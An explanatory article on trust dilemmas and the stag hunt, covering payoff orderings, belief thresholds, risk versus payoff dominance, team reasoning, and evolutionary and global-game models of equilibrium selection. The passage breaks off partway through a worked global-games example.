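# Trust Dilemmas: When the Risk of Being Exploited Defeats Cooperation

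## What is a trust dilemma?

A trust dilemma is a situation in which two or more parties would all do best by cooperating, but anyone who cooperates alone ends up worse off, so doubt about the others can be enough to make someone hold back. Cooperation can fail even when nobody is greedy or hostile. The standard example comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755), which imagines early humans hunting a deer together. Each man understands that he has to keep his position, but if a hare passes within his reach, he chases it, and once he has caught it, he cares little that his companions have lost the deer.

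Rousseau told the story to show that people who "did not even dream about tomorrow" kept a commitment only as long as it served their present interest. The worry about what the other hunters will do is a later addition. In *The Stag Hunt*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms (2001) noticed that the passage leaves much open, such as how the value of a hare compares with that of a share of the deer. He assumed that a hunter can catch a hare whatever the others do, that nobody can catch a deer alone, and that a share of the deer is worth much more than a hare. Under these assumptions, even a patient hunter has to consider whether another hunter has left his post, because waiting would then be wasted.

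### The game on one table

Game theorists reduce the story to a table. A *player* is anyone who makes a choice. An *action* is one of a player's options, which here are to cooperate (hunt stag) or to defect (hunt hare). A *payoff* is a number for how good an outcome is for a player, counting everything the player cares about. Both players choose without seeing the other's choice. Four letters stand for one player's payoffs: R for mutual cooperation, T for defecting when the other cooperates, P for mutual defection, and S for cooperating when the other defects. In this example, R = 10, T = 8, P = 5 and S = 1. Each cell below lists your payoff first and the other hunter's second.

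| | The other hunts stag (cooperates) | The other hunts hare (defects) |
|---|---|---|
| You hunt stag (cooperate) | 10, 10 | 1, 8 |
| You hunt hare (defect) | 8, 1 | 5, 5 |

A *best reply* is the action that gives you the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If the other player hunts stag, your best reply is stag, which gives you 10 rather than 8. If they hunt hare, your best reply is hare, which gives you 5 rather than 1. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing their own choice alone. The table has two, one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt hare. Hunters who have settled on hare may both know that they could get 10 each, but neither can get there alone, because whoever switches first drops from 5 to 1.

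Any two-player game with R > T ≥ P > S is called a *stag hunt*. The order of the payoffs determines which outcomes are equilibria, but a hunter's best choice also depends on how likely the other is to cooperate and how large the gaps between the payoffs are. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) describes a hunter who will starve unless he eats today. He is likely to chase the rabbit even if he prefers venison and highly trusts his companions.

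Jervis argues that people may doubt a partner who shares their favorite outcome because he might misunderstand the situation, give in to impulse when he sees a rabbit, or doubt a third member of the group. Voicing the suspicion gives the others more reason to expect a defection. This makes them more likely to defect, so the suspicion becomes better founded.

### Fear and temptation

The *prisoner's dilemma* is much better known than the trust dilemma. In the version that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, a prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the confessor goes free and the silent one serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole, and if both stay silent, both get token sentences. Each robber does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both would prefer mutual silence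 to mutual confession.

Raising only T in the hunting table, from 8 to 12, turns it into a prisoner's dilemma, where the order is T > R > P > S. Defecting now gives a higher payoff against a cooperator (12 instead of 10) as well as against a defector (5 instead of 1), so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. A prisoner can see that confessing is better from his own payoffs alone, whereas a stag hunter also has to predict what the other hunter will do.

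In *Chicken*, the payoffs are ordered T > R > S > P. Two drivers race toward each other, and the one who swerves (cooperates) loses face, but a crash is worst for both. Each driver's best reply is to do the opposite of the other, so in equilibrium one swerves and one drives on. Biologists call this game hawk-dove. *Evolutionary Dilemmas in a Social Network* (2007) attributes its difficulty to greed.

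A player in these games can have two reasons to defect. *Fear* is present when P > S, because defecting then protects you from a defector. *Temptation*, which much of the literature calls greed, is present when T > R, because defecting against a cooperator then earns more than cooperating. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) measures fear by P − S and temptation by T − R, and sorts the games accordingly. Both terms describe payoffs and, as *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* stresses, do not refer to anything in the player's mind.

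| Game | T | R | P | S | Fear (P − S) | Temptation (T − R) | Equilibrium outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 8 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 4 | none | both cooperate, or both defect |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 12 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | both defect |
| Chicken | 12 | 10 | 5 | 6 | none | 2 | one cooperates, the other defects |
| Prisoner's delight | 8 | 10 | 5 | 6 | none | none | both cooperate |

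The last row is a game with neither motive. Its name, the prisoner's delight, comes from a later lecture, *Evolution and the social contract* (Skyrms, 2007), which illustrates three of the four games with two men in a rowboat. In the prisoner's delight, the men sit one behind the other, each with his own pair of oars, and a hot dinner waits across the lake. Each will row whatever the other does. In the stag hunt, an example that goes back to David Hume, they sit side by side with one oar each. A man who rows alone only turns the boat in circles, so each wants to row if the other does and to rest if he doesn't. In the prisoner's dilemma, they are back in the first boat, but there is no dinner and they are very tired. Both would still rather be across the lake than camp where they are, but each prefers not to row whatever the other does.

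The two motives call for different remedies. Convincing a stag hunter that you are certain to cooperate is enough, since cooperating is then his best reply too. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same assurance only shows a player that he can get 12 by defecting, so the payoffs themselves have to change. Researchers who train learning agents still sort their games this way. *Fairness over Equality* (2026), which deals with agents whose rewards differ, states both inequalities separately for each agent.

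### What it means to be exploited

In all these games, the exploited player is the one who cooperates alone and receives S. The effect on the other player varies a good deal from game to game.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects while the other cooperates gets T, the best payoff, and so has a reason to seek that outcome. The defector also gains at the cooperator's expense in chicken, though the cooperator still gets 6 rather than the 5 he would have had from a crash. In the stag hunt, the defector gets 8 when he could have had 10 by cooperating. He hurts both his partner and himself, perhaps only because he feared that his partner would defect. In Jervis's military terms, the prisoner's dilemma adds an offensive reason for defecting to the defensive one.

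Versions of the stag hunt also differ in whether a hare hunter benefits when the other player hunts stag. In Skyrms's basic version, a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, against 4 for a shared stag and nothing for hunting stag alone, so T = P. But Skyrms also allows for a hare hunter who does a little better when the other hunts stag, because there is then no competition for hares. This makes T > P. The same is true in the table of 10, 8, 5 and 1, where a hare hunter gets 8 if the other hunts stag and 5 if both hunt hare. It is also true of Jervis's ranking of outcomes for states, which places being armed while others are disarmed second, behind general disarmament and ahead of an arms race. The condition in *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (2024) covers both cases by letting T equal or exceed P.

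The equilibria are the same whether T = P or T > P. A hare hunter doesn't care what his partner does if T = P, but if T > P he hopes his partner will hunt the stag. This gives him a motive to encourage his partner to do so, which makes his encouragement harder to believe.

### Trust on one side only

Both stag hunters take a risk at the same time. Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995), in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, studied an investment experiment, now usually called the *trust game*, that puts the risk on one player. EconPort, an online library of economics experiments, gives an example in which two people start with $10 each. The first mover may send money to the second, and the experimenter triples whatever is sent. If the first mover sends everything, the first mover has $0 and the second has $40. The second mover then decides how much to return, if anything. If the second mover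 returns nothing, the first mover ends with $0. Any return between $10 and $30 leaves neither player worse off than at the start and at least one better off.

Here only the first mover has to fear being let down, since the second mover already has the money. The first mover also has no way to take advantage of anyone, so only the second mover faces temptation.

The trust game differs from a stag hunt played in turns because its second mover gains by keeping everything. If stag hunters moved in turn, the second would see the first go for the stag and follow him, because 10 is more than 8, so the first could set out without worry. In the trust game, a second mover who cares only about money will keep everything, and a first mover who expects this sends nothing. Trusting a fellow stag hunter means expecting him to see where his interest lies and to expect the same of you, while trusting the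 second mover means expecting a stranger to give up money. Berg and colleagues designed their experiment to exclude reputation, contracts and threats of punishment, and still concluded that people reciprocate.

### Playing once and playing again

Everything so far concerns *one-shot* games, which the players play only once. In a *repeated* game, the same players play more than one round, and each can base their choices on what the other did in earlier rounds. A player who defects now may therefore lose the other's cooperation later.

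This idea is much older than game theory. Thomas Hobbes used it to answer the "Foole", a character who thinks it reasonable for people to break agreements whenever doing so benefits them. Hobbes argued that others who know a man thinks this way will admit him to their society only by mistake. Hume described doing a service for someone he felt no kindness toward, because he expected one in return.

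Skyrms illustrates this argument with a prisoner's dilemma in which T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1, and each round has a 60% chance of being followed by another. The players choose between two strategies for the whole series. *Always Defect* defects in every round. *Grim*, which Skyrms calls Trigger, cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for good. Two Grim players can expect 7.5 each. A player who always defects against Grim gets 4 in the first round and 2 in each later round, for an expected total of 7. Two players who always defect can expect 5 each, and a Grim player who meets one can expect 4.

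The payoffs 7.5, 7, 5 and 4, in that order, are those of a stag hunt. *Tit-for-tat*, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, gives the same four payoffs when it replaces Grim. Players are still tempted to defect in every round, but when they choose between whole strategies, only the fear of being exploited remains. If the chance of another round is below one half, however, the repeated game is still a prisoner's dilemma.

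Repeating a prisoner's dilemma does not guarantee cooperation, because cooperation is only one equilibrium alongside another, and the players have to trust each other to reach it. Hobbes's reply persuades the Foole only if the Foole believes that the people around him are not fools as well. The repeated game matches the stag hunt exactly only because Skyrms allowed just two strategies. Real players have many more, so it is safer to say that a repeated prisoner's dilemma resembles a stag hunt.

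### The social contract as a stag hunt

Many economists call the stag hunt an *assurance game*, after Amartya Sen (1967), in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*. Sen was studying how much a society should save and invest, and compared two games with many players. As Hammond (2008) explains in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, the "isolation paradox" is a prisoner's dilemma with many players, while in the "assurance problem" each person wants to cooperate if everyone else does, and only then, but lacks assurance that they will. Another name, *common interest game*, refers to the outcome that everyone ranks first. Fang, Kimbrough and colleagues (2002) use *trust dilemma* in *On Adaptive Emergence of Trust Behavior in the Game of Stag Hunt*, and credit the name to earlier work by Grim and others. They chose the game because people naturally describe play in it as trusting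 or not trusting, but they treat cooperation only as trust-like behavior and make no claim about trust itself.

Sen's version involves many people, which makes the problem worse. Hume observed that two neighbors can agree to drain a meadow they share, since each knows what the other is thinking and sees that the project will fail without him. He thought a thousand people could never manage it. If success needs everyone, one likely defector is enough to make cooperation too risky for the rest.

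Skyrms used such examples to argue that the stag hunt, more than the prisoner's dilemma, should be the focal point for thinking about the *social contract*, the arrangement by which people leave a state of nature and live under common rules. Both the state of nature and life under the contract must be equilibria, since otherwise the first would be easy to leave and the second would not last. A one-shot prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium. A stag hunt has both, and moving from one to the other is risky for whoever goes first, while staying put is safe. Skyrms thinks that reforming an existing society has the same structure, with keeping the status quo corresponding to hunting hare. Research has nevertheless focused overwhelmingly on the prisoner's dilemma, and Skyrms suspects that this is because everyone wants to solve the hardest problem.

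The argument rules out the one-shot prisoner's dilemma as a model of any lasting social contract, but it is less convincing as a case for the stag hunt. Other games also have two equilibria, and in some of them the parties disagree about which is better, as people often do about the terms of a contract, so they have to bargain as well as trust each other. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are both usually inadequate models of relations between states, and calls for better models of how agreements are enforced when no authority stands above the parties.

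## When is defecting the safer choice?

A stag hunter is rarely certain that his partner will cooperate, and the four payoffs determine how confident he must be before cooperating makes sense.

### The belief threshold

Let p be the probability you assign to the other hunter cooperating. In the running example (R = 10, T = 8, P = 5, S = 1), hunting stag gives you 10 with probability p and 1 otherwise. Your expected payoff, the average weighted by probability, is 10p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 9p. The expected payoff from hunting hare is 8p + 5(1 − p), or 5 + 3p. Hunting stag has the higher expected payoff when 1 + 9p > 5 + 3p, which means p > 2/3.

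With letters in place of the numbers, cooperating pays more when

pR + (1 − p)S > pT + (1 − p)P,

which rearranges to

p(R − T) > (1 − p)(P − S).

R − T is what you gain by cooperating with a cooperator, and P − S is what you lose by cooperating with a defector. Solving for p gives the *belief threshold*:

p* = (P − S) / [(R − T) + (P − S)].

Cooperating has the higher expected payoff only if p exceeds p*. The beliefs below p* make up the *basin of attraction of defection*, which here covers two thirds of all possible beliefs. A hunter who thinks his partner is 60% likely to cooperate should therefore hunt hare, even though mutual cooperation gives twice the payoff of mutual defection. The next table changes one payoff at a time.

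| Change to the running example | R − T | P − S | p* | Better action at p = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4 | 2/3 | hare |
| S rises from 1 to 4 | 2 | 1 | 1/3 | stag |
| T falls from 8 to 6 | 4 | 4 | 1/2 | equal |
| R rises from 10 to 14 | 6 | 4 | 2/5 | stag |
| P falls from 5 to 3 | 2 | 2 | 1/2 | equal |

Raising S has the largest effect here, since it cuts the loss from misplaced trust from 4 to 1. Adding the same amount to R and T has no effect. If a cooperating partner brought you an extra 100 whatever you did, mutual cooperation would give you 110 and mutual defection 5, but you would still have to be more than two-thirds sure that they would cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma with T = 12, the formula gives p* = 2. Since a probability can't exceed 1, no belief about the other player makes cooperation the better choice.

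### Risk dominance

In a symmetric game with two actions, the *risk-dominant* equilibrium is the one whose action is the better reply to an opponent equally likely to choose either action. In the running example, stag gives 5.5 on average against such an opponent and hare gives 6.5, so mutual defection is risk dominant. Mutual cooperation is *payoff dominant*, meaning no other equilibrium makes any player better off. Defection is risk dominant exactly when p* is above one half.

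*A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (Harsanyi and Selten, 1988) gives the general definition, which also covers players with different payoffs. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses from deviating alone. A hunter who deviates from mutual cooperation loses R − T = 2, so the product is 2 × 2 = 4. A hunter who deviates from mutual defection loses P − S = 4, so the product is 4 × 4 = 16, and defection is risk dominant. In any symmetric game, the two losses at an equilibrium are equal, so defection is risk dominant when P − S is larger than R − T, which is true exactly when p* > 1/2.

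The two definitions can give different answers when the players' payoffs differ. Suppose your partner has food at home, so that hunting stag alone leaves him with 4 rather than 1. His losses are now 2 and 1, while yours are still 2 and 4. Both products equal 4, so neither equilibrium is risk dominant. If he had slightly more food, mutual cooperation would be risk dominant, but you would still hunt hare if you thought he was only 50% likely to cooperate.

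Multiplying the losses may look arbitrary, but Harsanyi and Selten derived the rule from four requirements:

- The rule must either rank one equilibrium above the other or declare a tie.
- It must declare a tie when the game is symmetric and the players prefer opposite equilibria.
- It may depend only on which action is the best reply to which belief.
- Making an equilibrium more attractive to one player must not count against it.

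In *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, van Damme and Carlsson (1993) call these axioms convincing. The third requirement is why the extra 100 changed nothing.

*p-Dominance and Belief Potential* (Shin, Rob and Morris, 1995) generalizes the belief threshold to games with more than two actions. An equilibrium is p-dominant if each player's action is a best reply whenever that player believes the others will do their part with probability at least p. In the running example, mutual cooperation is 2/3-dominant and mutual defection is 1/3-dominant.

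### Why one half?

The simplest reason for the benchmark is the *principle of indifference*, which treats possibilities as equally likely when there is no evidence for one over another. Harsanyi and Selten gave a more elaborate reason. They imagined an outside observer who doesn't know how likely a hunter thinks his partner is to hunt stag, and who treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. In the running example, a hunter hunts stag when that probability is above 2/3, so the observer predicts stag with probability 1/3. If both hunters start from this prediction, both hunt hare, because 1/3 is below 2/3. In general, for a threshold p*, the observer predicts stag with probability 1 − p*, which exceeds p* only if p* is below one half.

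Van Damme and Carlsson consider this procedure somewhat ad hoc, and obtain the same result from a small amount of uncertainty about payoffs. In their game, a shared stag is worth 1 to each hunter, hunting stag alone is worth 0, and a hare is worth x. Each hunter has a slightly inaccurate estimate of x. A hunter with an estimate above 1 hunts hare whatever the other does, and one with an estimate below 0 hunts stag. If a hunter's estimate is just under 1, his partner's may well be above 1, so he hunts hare too, and the same reasoning extends to lower and lower estimates. Similar reasoning extends stag hunting upward from 0. The two arguments meet at a cut-off, where a hunter thinks his partner's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower than his own, and so expects him to hunt stag with probability 1/2. Hunting stag is then worth 1/2 on average, so the cut-off must be x = 1/2, which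 is where p* = 1/2.

This argument requires players to observe a common value with some error, such as the number of hares in the forest. Van Damme and Carlsson note that Rousseau's story instead suggests a hare that happens to run past one hunter and not another. If such encounters are independent across hunters and rare enough, mutual cooperation remains an equilibrium even when p* is well above one half.

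Another objection, made by Gold and Colman (2018) in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, is that treating a rational opponent like a coin is a fallacy. If a 50–50 belief made hare the rational choice for you, your partner could work this out and would hunt hare for certain, contradicting your belief. The objection is sound against the principle of indifference but weaker against van Damme and Carlsson, whose hunters hold a 50–50 belief only at the cut-off, where it is correct. It is also weaker against Harsanyi and Selten, who treat their prediction as a starting point that players adjust until beliefs and plans agree.

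You don't need a benchmark when you have evidence about what others will do. In the running example, if 80% of your village hunts stag, hunting stag is the better choice for you too, even though mutual defection is risk dominant.

### Caution and the worst case

*Risk aversion* is a preference for a sure amount over a gamble with the same average. In the running example, a hunter doesn't need to be risk averse to choose hare at 50–50, because hare is better on average. Hare is also a gamble, between 8 and 5. Risk aversion can still affect which equilibrium is risk dominant when the payoffs are amounts of money. Suppose R = $10, T = $6, P = $5 and S = $2. If hunters care only about the average amount, the threshold is 3/7, or 0.43, so stag is risk dominant. If they value a sum at its square root, so that each further dollar matters less, the threshold rises to about 0.54 and hare becomes risk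 dominant. *Playing it Safe* (2023) identifies a condition on the payoffs, which it calls safety, under which greater risk aversion does not change which equilibrium is selected.

*Maximin* means choosing the action with the best worst case, regardless of probabilities. In a stag hunt it always selects hare, because hare's worst payoff, P, is higher than stag's, S. When S = 4, the worst cases are 5 for hare and 4 for stag, so maximin selects hare while risk dominance selects stag. *Cooperation, Norms, and Revolutions* (2010) confuses the two when it describes the risk-dominant solution as the one that "minimizes the maximum damage". *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) finds that agents' attitudes to risk decide whether a large population selects the maximin or the payoff-dominant equilibrium in the long run.

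Payoff dominance compares only what players get when they coordinate, so it ignores S, the payoff for cooperating while the other player defects. Mutual cooperation is payoff dominant whether S is 4, 1 or −1,000.

### Larger groups

Suppose that n hunters catch the stag only if all of them cooperate. Each then gets 10, while a hunter whose companions let him down gets 0 and a hare is worth 5. If each of the others cooperates independently with probability q, all n − 1 of them do so with probability q multiplied by itself n − 1 times. Cooperating is worth it when

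10qⁿ⁻¹ > 5.

The chance q that each other hunter cooperates has to be above 0.5 with two hunters, 0.71 with three, and about 0.93 with ten. Hume's thousand neighbors would each need to be 99.93% reliable. If the group can spare one of the ten hunters, the threshold drops from 0.93 to 0.82.

How confident you need to be depends heavily on whether your companions decide independently. If all nine act on the same rumor, they will cooperate or defect together, and you only need to be more than 50% sure that the rumor will lead them to hunt the stag.

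Because the answer depends on such assumptions, criteria that agree for two players can disagree for larger groups. Van Damme and Carlsson compare four of them. The first, proposed by Werner Güth, keeps the product of deviation losses. The second, Harsanyi and Selten's full procedure, predicts each hunter's choice by assuming that each expects the others to act as a bloc, then treats the predicted choices as independent. The third is the argument from noisy estimates. In the fourth, from Güth and Kalkofen, each hunter chooses the best response to companions who independently cooperate with probability one half. Under each criterion, hunters who must all cooperate to catch the stag should give up on it when a hare is worth more than the value listed below.

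| Criterion | 2 hunters | 3 hunters | 10 hunters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of deviation losses | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance | 5 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| Noisy estimates of the hare's value | 5 | 3.3 | 1 |
| Companions at 50–50 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.02 |

Under the noise argument, the cut-off for ten hunters is a hare worth 1. If one hunter's estimate of the hare's value is at the cut-off, the other nine all hunt stag only if their estimates are lower than his, which has a probability of one in ten. If a hare is worth 1.5, ten hunters should therefore hunt hare according to this argument, but stag according to Harsanyi and Selten's.

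Güth himself conceded that the product of losses may miss part of the strategic situation, and its indifference to group size is hard to defend. The other three criteria all favor cooperation less as the group grows. In groups, the risk-dominant equilibrium may not have the larger basin of attraction. With three hunters and a hare worth 3, mutual cooperation is risk dominant, but cooperating is the better choice only if each companion is more than 55% likely to cooperate, so defection has the larger basin. Only the 50–50 criterion always picks the equilibrium with the larger basin, which here is hare. *Evolutionary and asymptotic stability in symmetric multi-player games* examines how risk dominance and basin size are related in three-player games. The difference matters for populations that learn or evolve, since a larger basin makes an equilibrium easier to reach.

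### Which equilibrium should rational players choose?

Suppose that both hunters in the running example are rational, know the payoffs, and know all this about each other. Harsanyi and Selten wanted a theory that selects one equilibrium as the solution of any game. In 1988 they ranked payoff dominance above risk dominance, so their solution was for both hunters to hunt the stag. As Gold and Colman explain, Harsanyi and Selten thought that risk dominance mattered only when players were uncertain about each other, and that a single best equilibrium made it obvious what to do.

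A related argument uses Thomas Schelling's idea of tacit bargaining. Two hunters who could talk would persuade each other to hunt stag, and since they both know this, they can reach the same conclusion without talking. Van Damme and Carlsson reply that this comes close to assuming collective rationality. They also ask whether you would accept a bet that wins you $10,000 if another person accepts a similar bet, but loses you $90,000 if that person declines. Accepting is payoff dominant, but to gain on average you would have to be more than 90% sure that the other person will accept. Van Damme and Carlsson believe many people would hesitate even if they could talk to the other person first.

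Robert Aumann objected that talking might achieve nothing. In his stag hunt, R = 9, T = 8, P = 7 and S = 0, so p* = 7/8. Even a hunter who plans to hunt hare wants his partner to hunt stag, because he then gets 8 instead of 7. A hunter would therefore propose the stag whatever he planned to do, so his partner learns nothing from the proposal.

This convinced Harsanyi, who gave up the payoff-dominance principle. In *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (1995), he measures how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy, uses this to estimate how likely each equilibrium is to emerge, and selects the most likely one. The theory gives priority to risk and does not compare payoffs between equilibria.

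Aumann's argument supports a weaker conclusion than this reversal. It applies only if T > P, and in Skyrms's basic version T = P, so a hare hunter gains nothing by lying. Even where it applies, the argument shows only that a promise doesn't give the hunters a reason to expect stag, not that they have a reason to expect hare.

### Asking what we should do

Standard game theory does not fully justify cooperation even when the danger is removed from the game. In the *Hi-Lo* game, two players get 2 each if both choose high, 1 each if both choose low, and nothing if their choices differ. High is both payoff dominant and risk dominant, and Gold and Colman report that virtually everyone chooses it. But a player using standard game theory can conclude only that they should choose high if the other player will. The other player is in the same position, so the reasoning is circular.

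Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach separately developed the theory of *team reasoning* in response to puzzles like this, as Gold recounts in a handbook chapter. An ordinary player asks "What should I do?", and the answer depends on what the other player will do. A team reasoner asks "What should we do?", looks for the combination of actions that is best for the group, and does her part in it. In a stag hunt, that combination is mutual cooperation, so both hunters hunt stag if it is common knowledge that they both reason this way.

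Caring about the other player is not enough to produce this result. Suppose each hunter in the running example judges outcomes by the average of both hunters' payoffs. Mutual cooperation is then worth 10, mutual defection 5, and a mismatch 4.5. The threshold falls from 2/3 to 1/12, but mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because a hunter who switches to cooperation alone lowers the average from 5 to 4.5. According to *Cooperation, Fairness and Team Reasoning*, most theorists of team reasoning hold that no credible change in the payoffs can reproduce team reasoning's recommendations.

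Real hunters don't know how their partners reason, and Bacharach and Sugden disagree about this case. Bacharach's team reasoner maximizes the group's expected payoff, given some probability that the other player is also a team reasoner. Suppose that the group's payoff is the sum of the two individual payoffs and that anyone who isn't a team reasoner hunts hare. The group gets 20 if both hunt stag, 9 if only one does, and 10 if both hunt hare. A team reasoner should therefore hunt stag if the probability that the other is one too is above 1/11. If she considered only her own payoffs, she would need a probability above 2/3, so between 1/11 and 2/3 she accepts a lower expected payoff for herself for the sake of the group.

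Sugden's team reasoners cooperate only when they have reason to believe that the others will too, for example because of an established convention. This protects them from being exploited, but it also brings back the doubt about whether the others will cooperate, which is what made the stag hunt difficult.

Neither version shows that a hunter ought to think as a member of a team. Bacharach treats identifying with a group as a psychological process that people do not choose. Sugden thinks people can choose it, but that rationality does not require them to. Gold and Colman conclude that hunting stag is rational for someone who already identifies with the group, but they doubt that anyone can prove that identifying with the group is itself rational. They think the case for doing so is more likely to be a moral one.

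## Why might a population settle on the worse equilibrium?

Harsanyi, Selten and Bacharach wrote about hunters who reason carefully about each other. Most people look at what others have been doing and respond to it, sometimes carelessly. In most game-theoretic models of such people, the population ends up at the risk-dominant equilibrium. In the running example (R = 10, T = 8, P = 5, S = 1), that means everyone hunts hare. In a second family of theories, players are fully rational but slightly unsure about the payoffs, and they often end up at the same equilibrium.

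### Counting errors

Suppose 100 hunters in a village all play the running example with each other, round after round. Each hunter looks at what the other 99 did in the last round and chooses the best reply. Since p* = 2/3, he hunts stag if more than 66 of them did, and hare if fewer than 66 did. The village ends up with everyone hunting stag or everyone hunting hare, depending on how many hunt stag in the first round, and stays there.

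Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) added errors to the model. *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer, 2010) sets out their version in detail. Each hunter has a small probability ε of doing the opposite of what the rule prescribes. He may be careless, experimenting, or new and unaware of the village's history. If enough hunters err in the same round, the village switches to the other equilibrium. It takes 67 errors to switch an all-hare village but only 34 to switch an all-stag one, because each remaining stag hunter then sees just 65 of the 99 others hunting stag.

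The errors are independent, so the probability of 67 errors in one round shrinks like ε⁶⁷ and the probability of 34 shrinks like ε³⁴. As errors become rarer, 67 errors become negligibly likely compared with 34, and the village spends nearly all its time hunting hare, wherever it started. An equilibrium is *stochastically stable* if the share of time the population spends there does not fall to zero as ε approaches zero. In a large enough population playing a two-action game, this is always the risk-dominant equilibrium, because more than half the population has to err to leave it and less than half has to err to reach it.

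Young (1993) obtained the same result in a different setting, where players come from separate groups, such as buyers and sellers, and each player sees only a random sample of recent play.

### How long is the long run?

The argument is about where the village spends its time in the long run, which may come far too late to matter. The table gives the average wait until enough hunters make a mistake in the same round, assuming everyone revises their choice every round.

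| Hunters | Error rate | Rounds until an all-stag village tips | Rounds until an all-hare village tips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 970 | 12 million |
| 100 | 5% | 8 × 10¹⁸ | 3 × 10⁶¹ |
| 100 | 20% | 1,400 | 3 × 10²³ |

The theory makes a useful prediction for ten hunters, but a hundred hunters who err 5% of the time and play one round per second would need about 250 billion years to abandon the stag. Kandori, Mailath and Rob acknowledged this problem and gave the example of the QWERTY keyboard. Many people consider it inefficient, but its users will never all switch at once by accident. A large population that mixes freely therefore settles on an equilibrium that depends largely on its history.

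The last row of the table shows that the wait can be much shorter if errors are more common. *Fast convergence in evolutionary equilibrium selection* extends this result to fully mixed populations of any size, and finds that selection is sharp and fast when the noise is fairly small but not extremely small. Aumann's stag hunt, where p* = 7/8, illustrates why. If hunters err slightly more than one time in eight, the usual number of errors is enough to make an all-stag village of any size switch to hare, while an all-hare village keeps hunting hare.

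### Trouble with the neighbors

Ellison (1993) showed in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* that the wait can also be short when people deal with only a few neighbors. Suppose the 100 hunters live around a lake, and each hunts equally often with his left and right neighbors. Since p* = 2/3, one neighbor hunting hare is enough to make a hunter choose hare too.

If two adjacent hunters hunt hare by mistake in the same round, each gives the other a reason to keep doing so. The hunters on either side then switch too, and the group grows by two each round until everyone around the lake hunts hare, 49 rounds later. At an error rate of 5%, such a pair appears about once every five rounds. Two adjacent stag hunters in an all-hare village would both go back to hare, since each still has a hare hunter on his other side. For the village to return to stag, at least 50 hunters would have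 to err, because any two adjacent hare hunters can start the spread again.

The size of the neighborhood matters because one or two errors make little difference in a village of 100, but can account for half of a hunter's neighbors around the lake. On a grid where each hunter has four neighbors, hare hunting doesn't spread as easily by itself, but a cluster of hare hunters can grow one error at a time. The wait still doesn't depend on the size of the population.

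*Coordination and local interaction* (1998) provides some experimental support for this. People repeatedly played a three-player game with a payoff-dominant and a risk-dominant equilibrium. Those in fixed groups quickly reached the payoff-dominant one, while those who played with their neighbors around a circle eventually reached the risk-dominant one. Players in both settings had few partners, so that alone can't explain the difference. Neighborhoods on a circle overlap, which lets a loss of trust in one place spread to the rest.

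### What kind of errors?

The counting argument assumes that people err equally often in both equilibria. As Weidenholzer explains, Bergin and Lipman showed that the prediction can flip without this assumption. Hunters happy with stag may experiment less than hunters stuck with hare. If a hunter errs with probability ε when everyone hunts hare, but only ε³ when everyone hunts stag, the probability of leaving all-stag shrinks like ε¹⁰², while the probability of leaving all-hare shrinks like ε⁶⁷, so the village hunts stag in the long run. The difference in error rates has to be drastic, however. If hare hunters only erred twice as often, 67 errors would still be far less likely than 34 once errors were rare.

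Kim and Wong found that adding an action nobody would deliberately choose can reverse the result. Suppose a hunter can also set fire to the forest. He loses 1,500 whatever the others do, while any hare hunter he meets loses 1,000 and any stag hunter loses 500. If one hunter in an all-hare village does this by mistake, stag becomes the best reply for everyone else, because stag hunters lose less from the fire. The village can then switch from hare to stag after one mistake instead of 67.

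Both objections are weak around the lake if the population is large. A few errors are still enough to start the spread of hare hunting, but the number of errors needed to reverse it grows with the population.

### A grain of doubt

The second family of theories does not rely on errors. Van Damme and Carlsson's hunters, who have slightly inaccurate estimates of a hare's value, play what is now called a *global game*, in which chance determines the payoffs and each player observes them with a little noise. A choice is *dominated* if another choice is better whatever the other player does. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, van Damme and Carlsson (1993) proved that in games with two players and two actions, players who keep ruling out dominated choices must play the risk-dominant equilibrium as the noise vanishes.

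Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, work through an example of theirs in which two people decide whether to invest. Your payoffs depend on a number θ:

| | The other invests | The other stays out |
|---|---|---|
| You invest | θ | θ − 1 |
| You stay out | 0 | 0 |

The expected payoff from investing is θ minus the probability that the other player stays out, so investing is better when θ is larger than that probability. If both players know θ exactly, they both invest when it is above 1 and both stay out when it is below 0. Between 0 and 1, the game has two equilibria, like a stag hunt. The belief threshold is 1 − θ, so investing is risk dominant when θ is above 1/2.

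Now let each player see only a private signal, equal to θ plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. You have no other information about θ, so your signal is your best estimate. The players can then rule out choices step by step:

- With a signal below 0, you expect to lose by investing even if the other invests, so you stay out.
- With a signal of 0.1, investing is worthwhile only if the other is less than 10% likely to stay out. But there is a 24% chance that the other's signal is below 0, in which case they certainly stay out. So you stay out too, and the same is true for every signal up to about 0.15.
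- You both now know that nobody with a signal below 0.15 invests. This rules out investing up to 0.25, which in turn rules it out up to 0.31, then 0.36, then 0.40.

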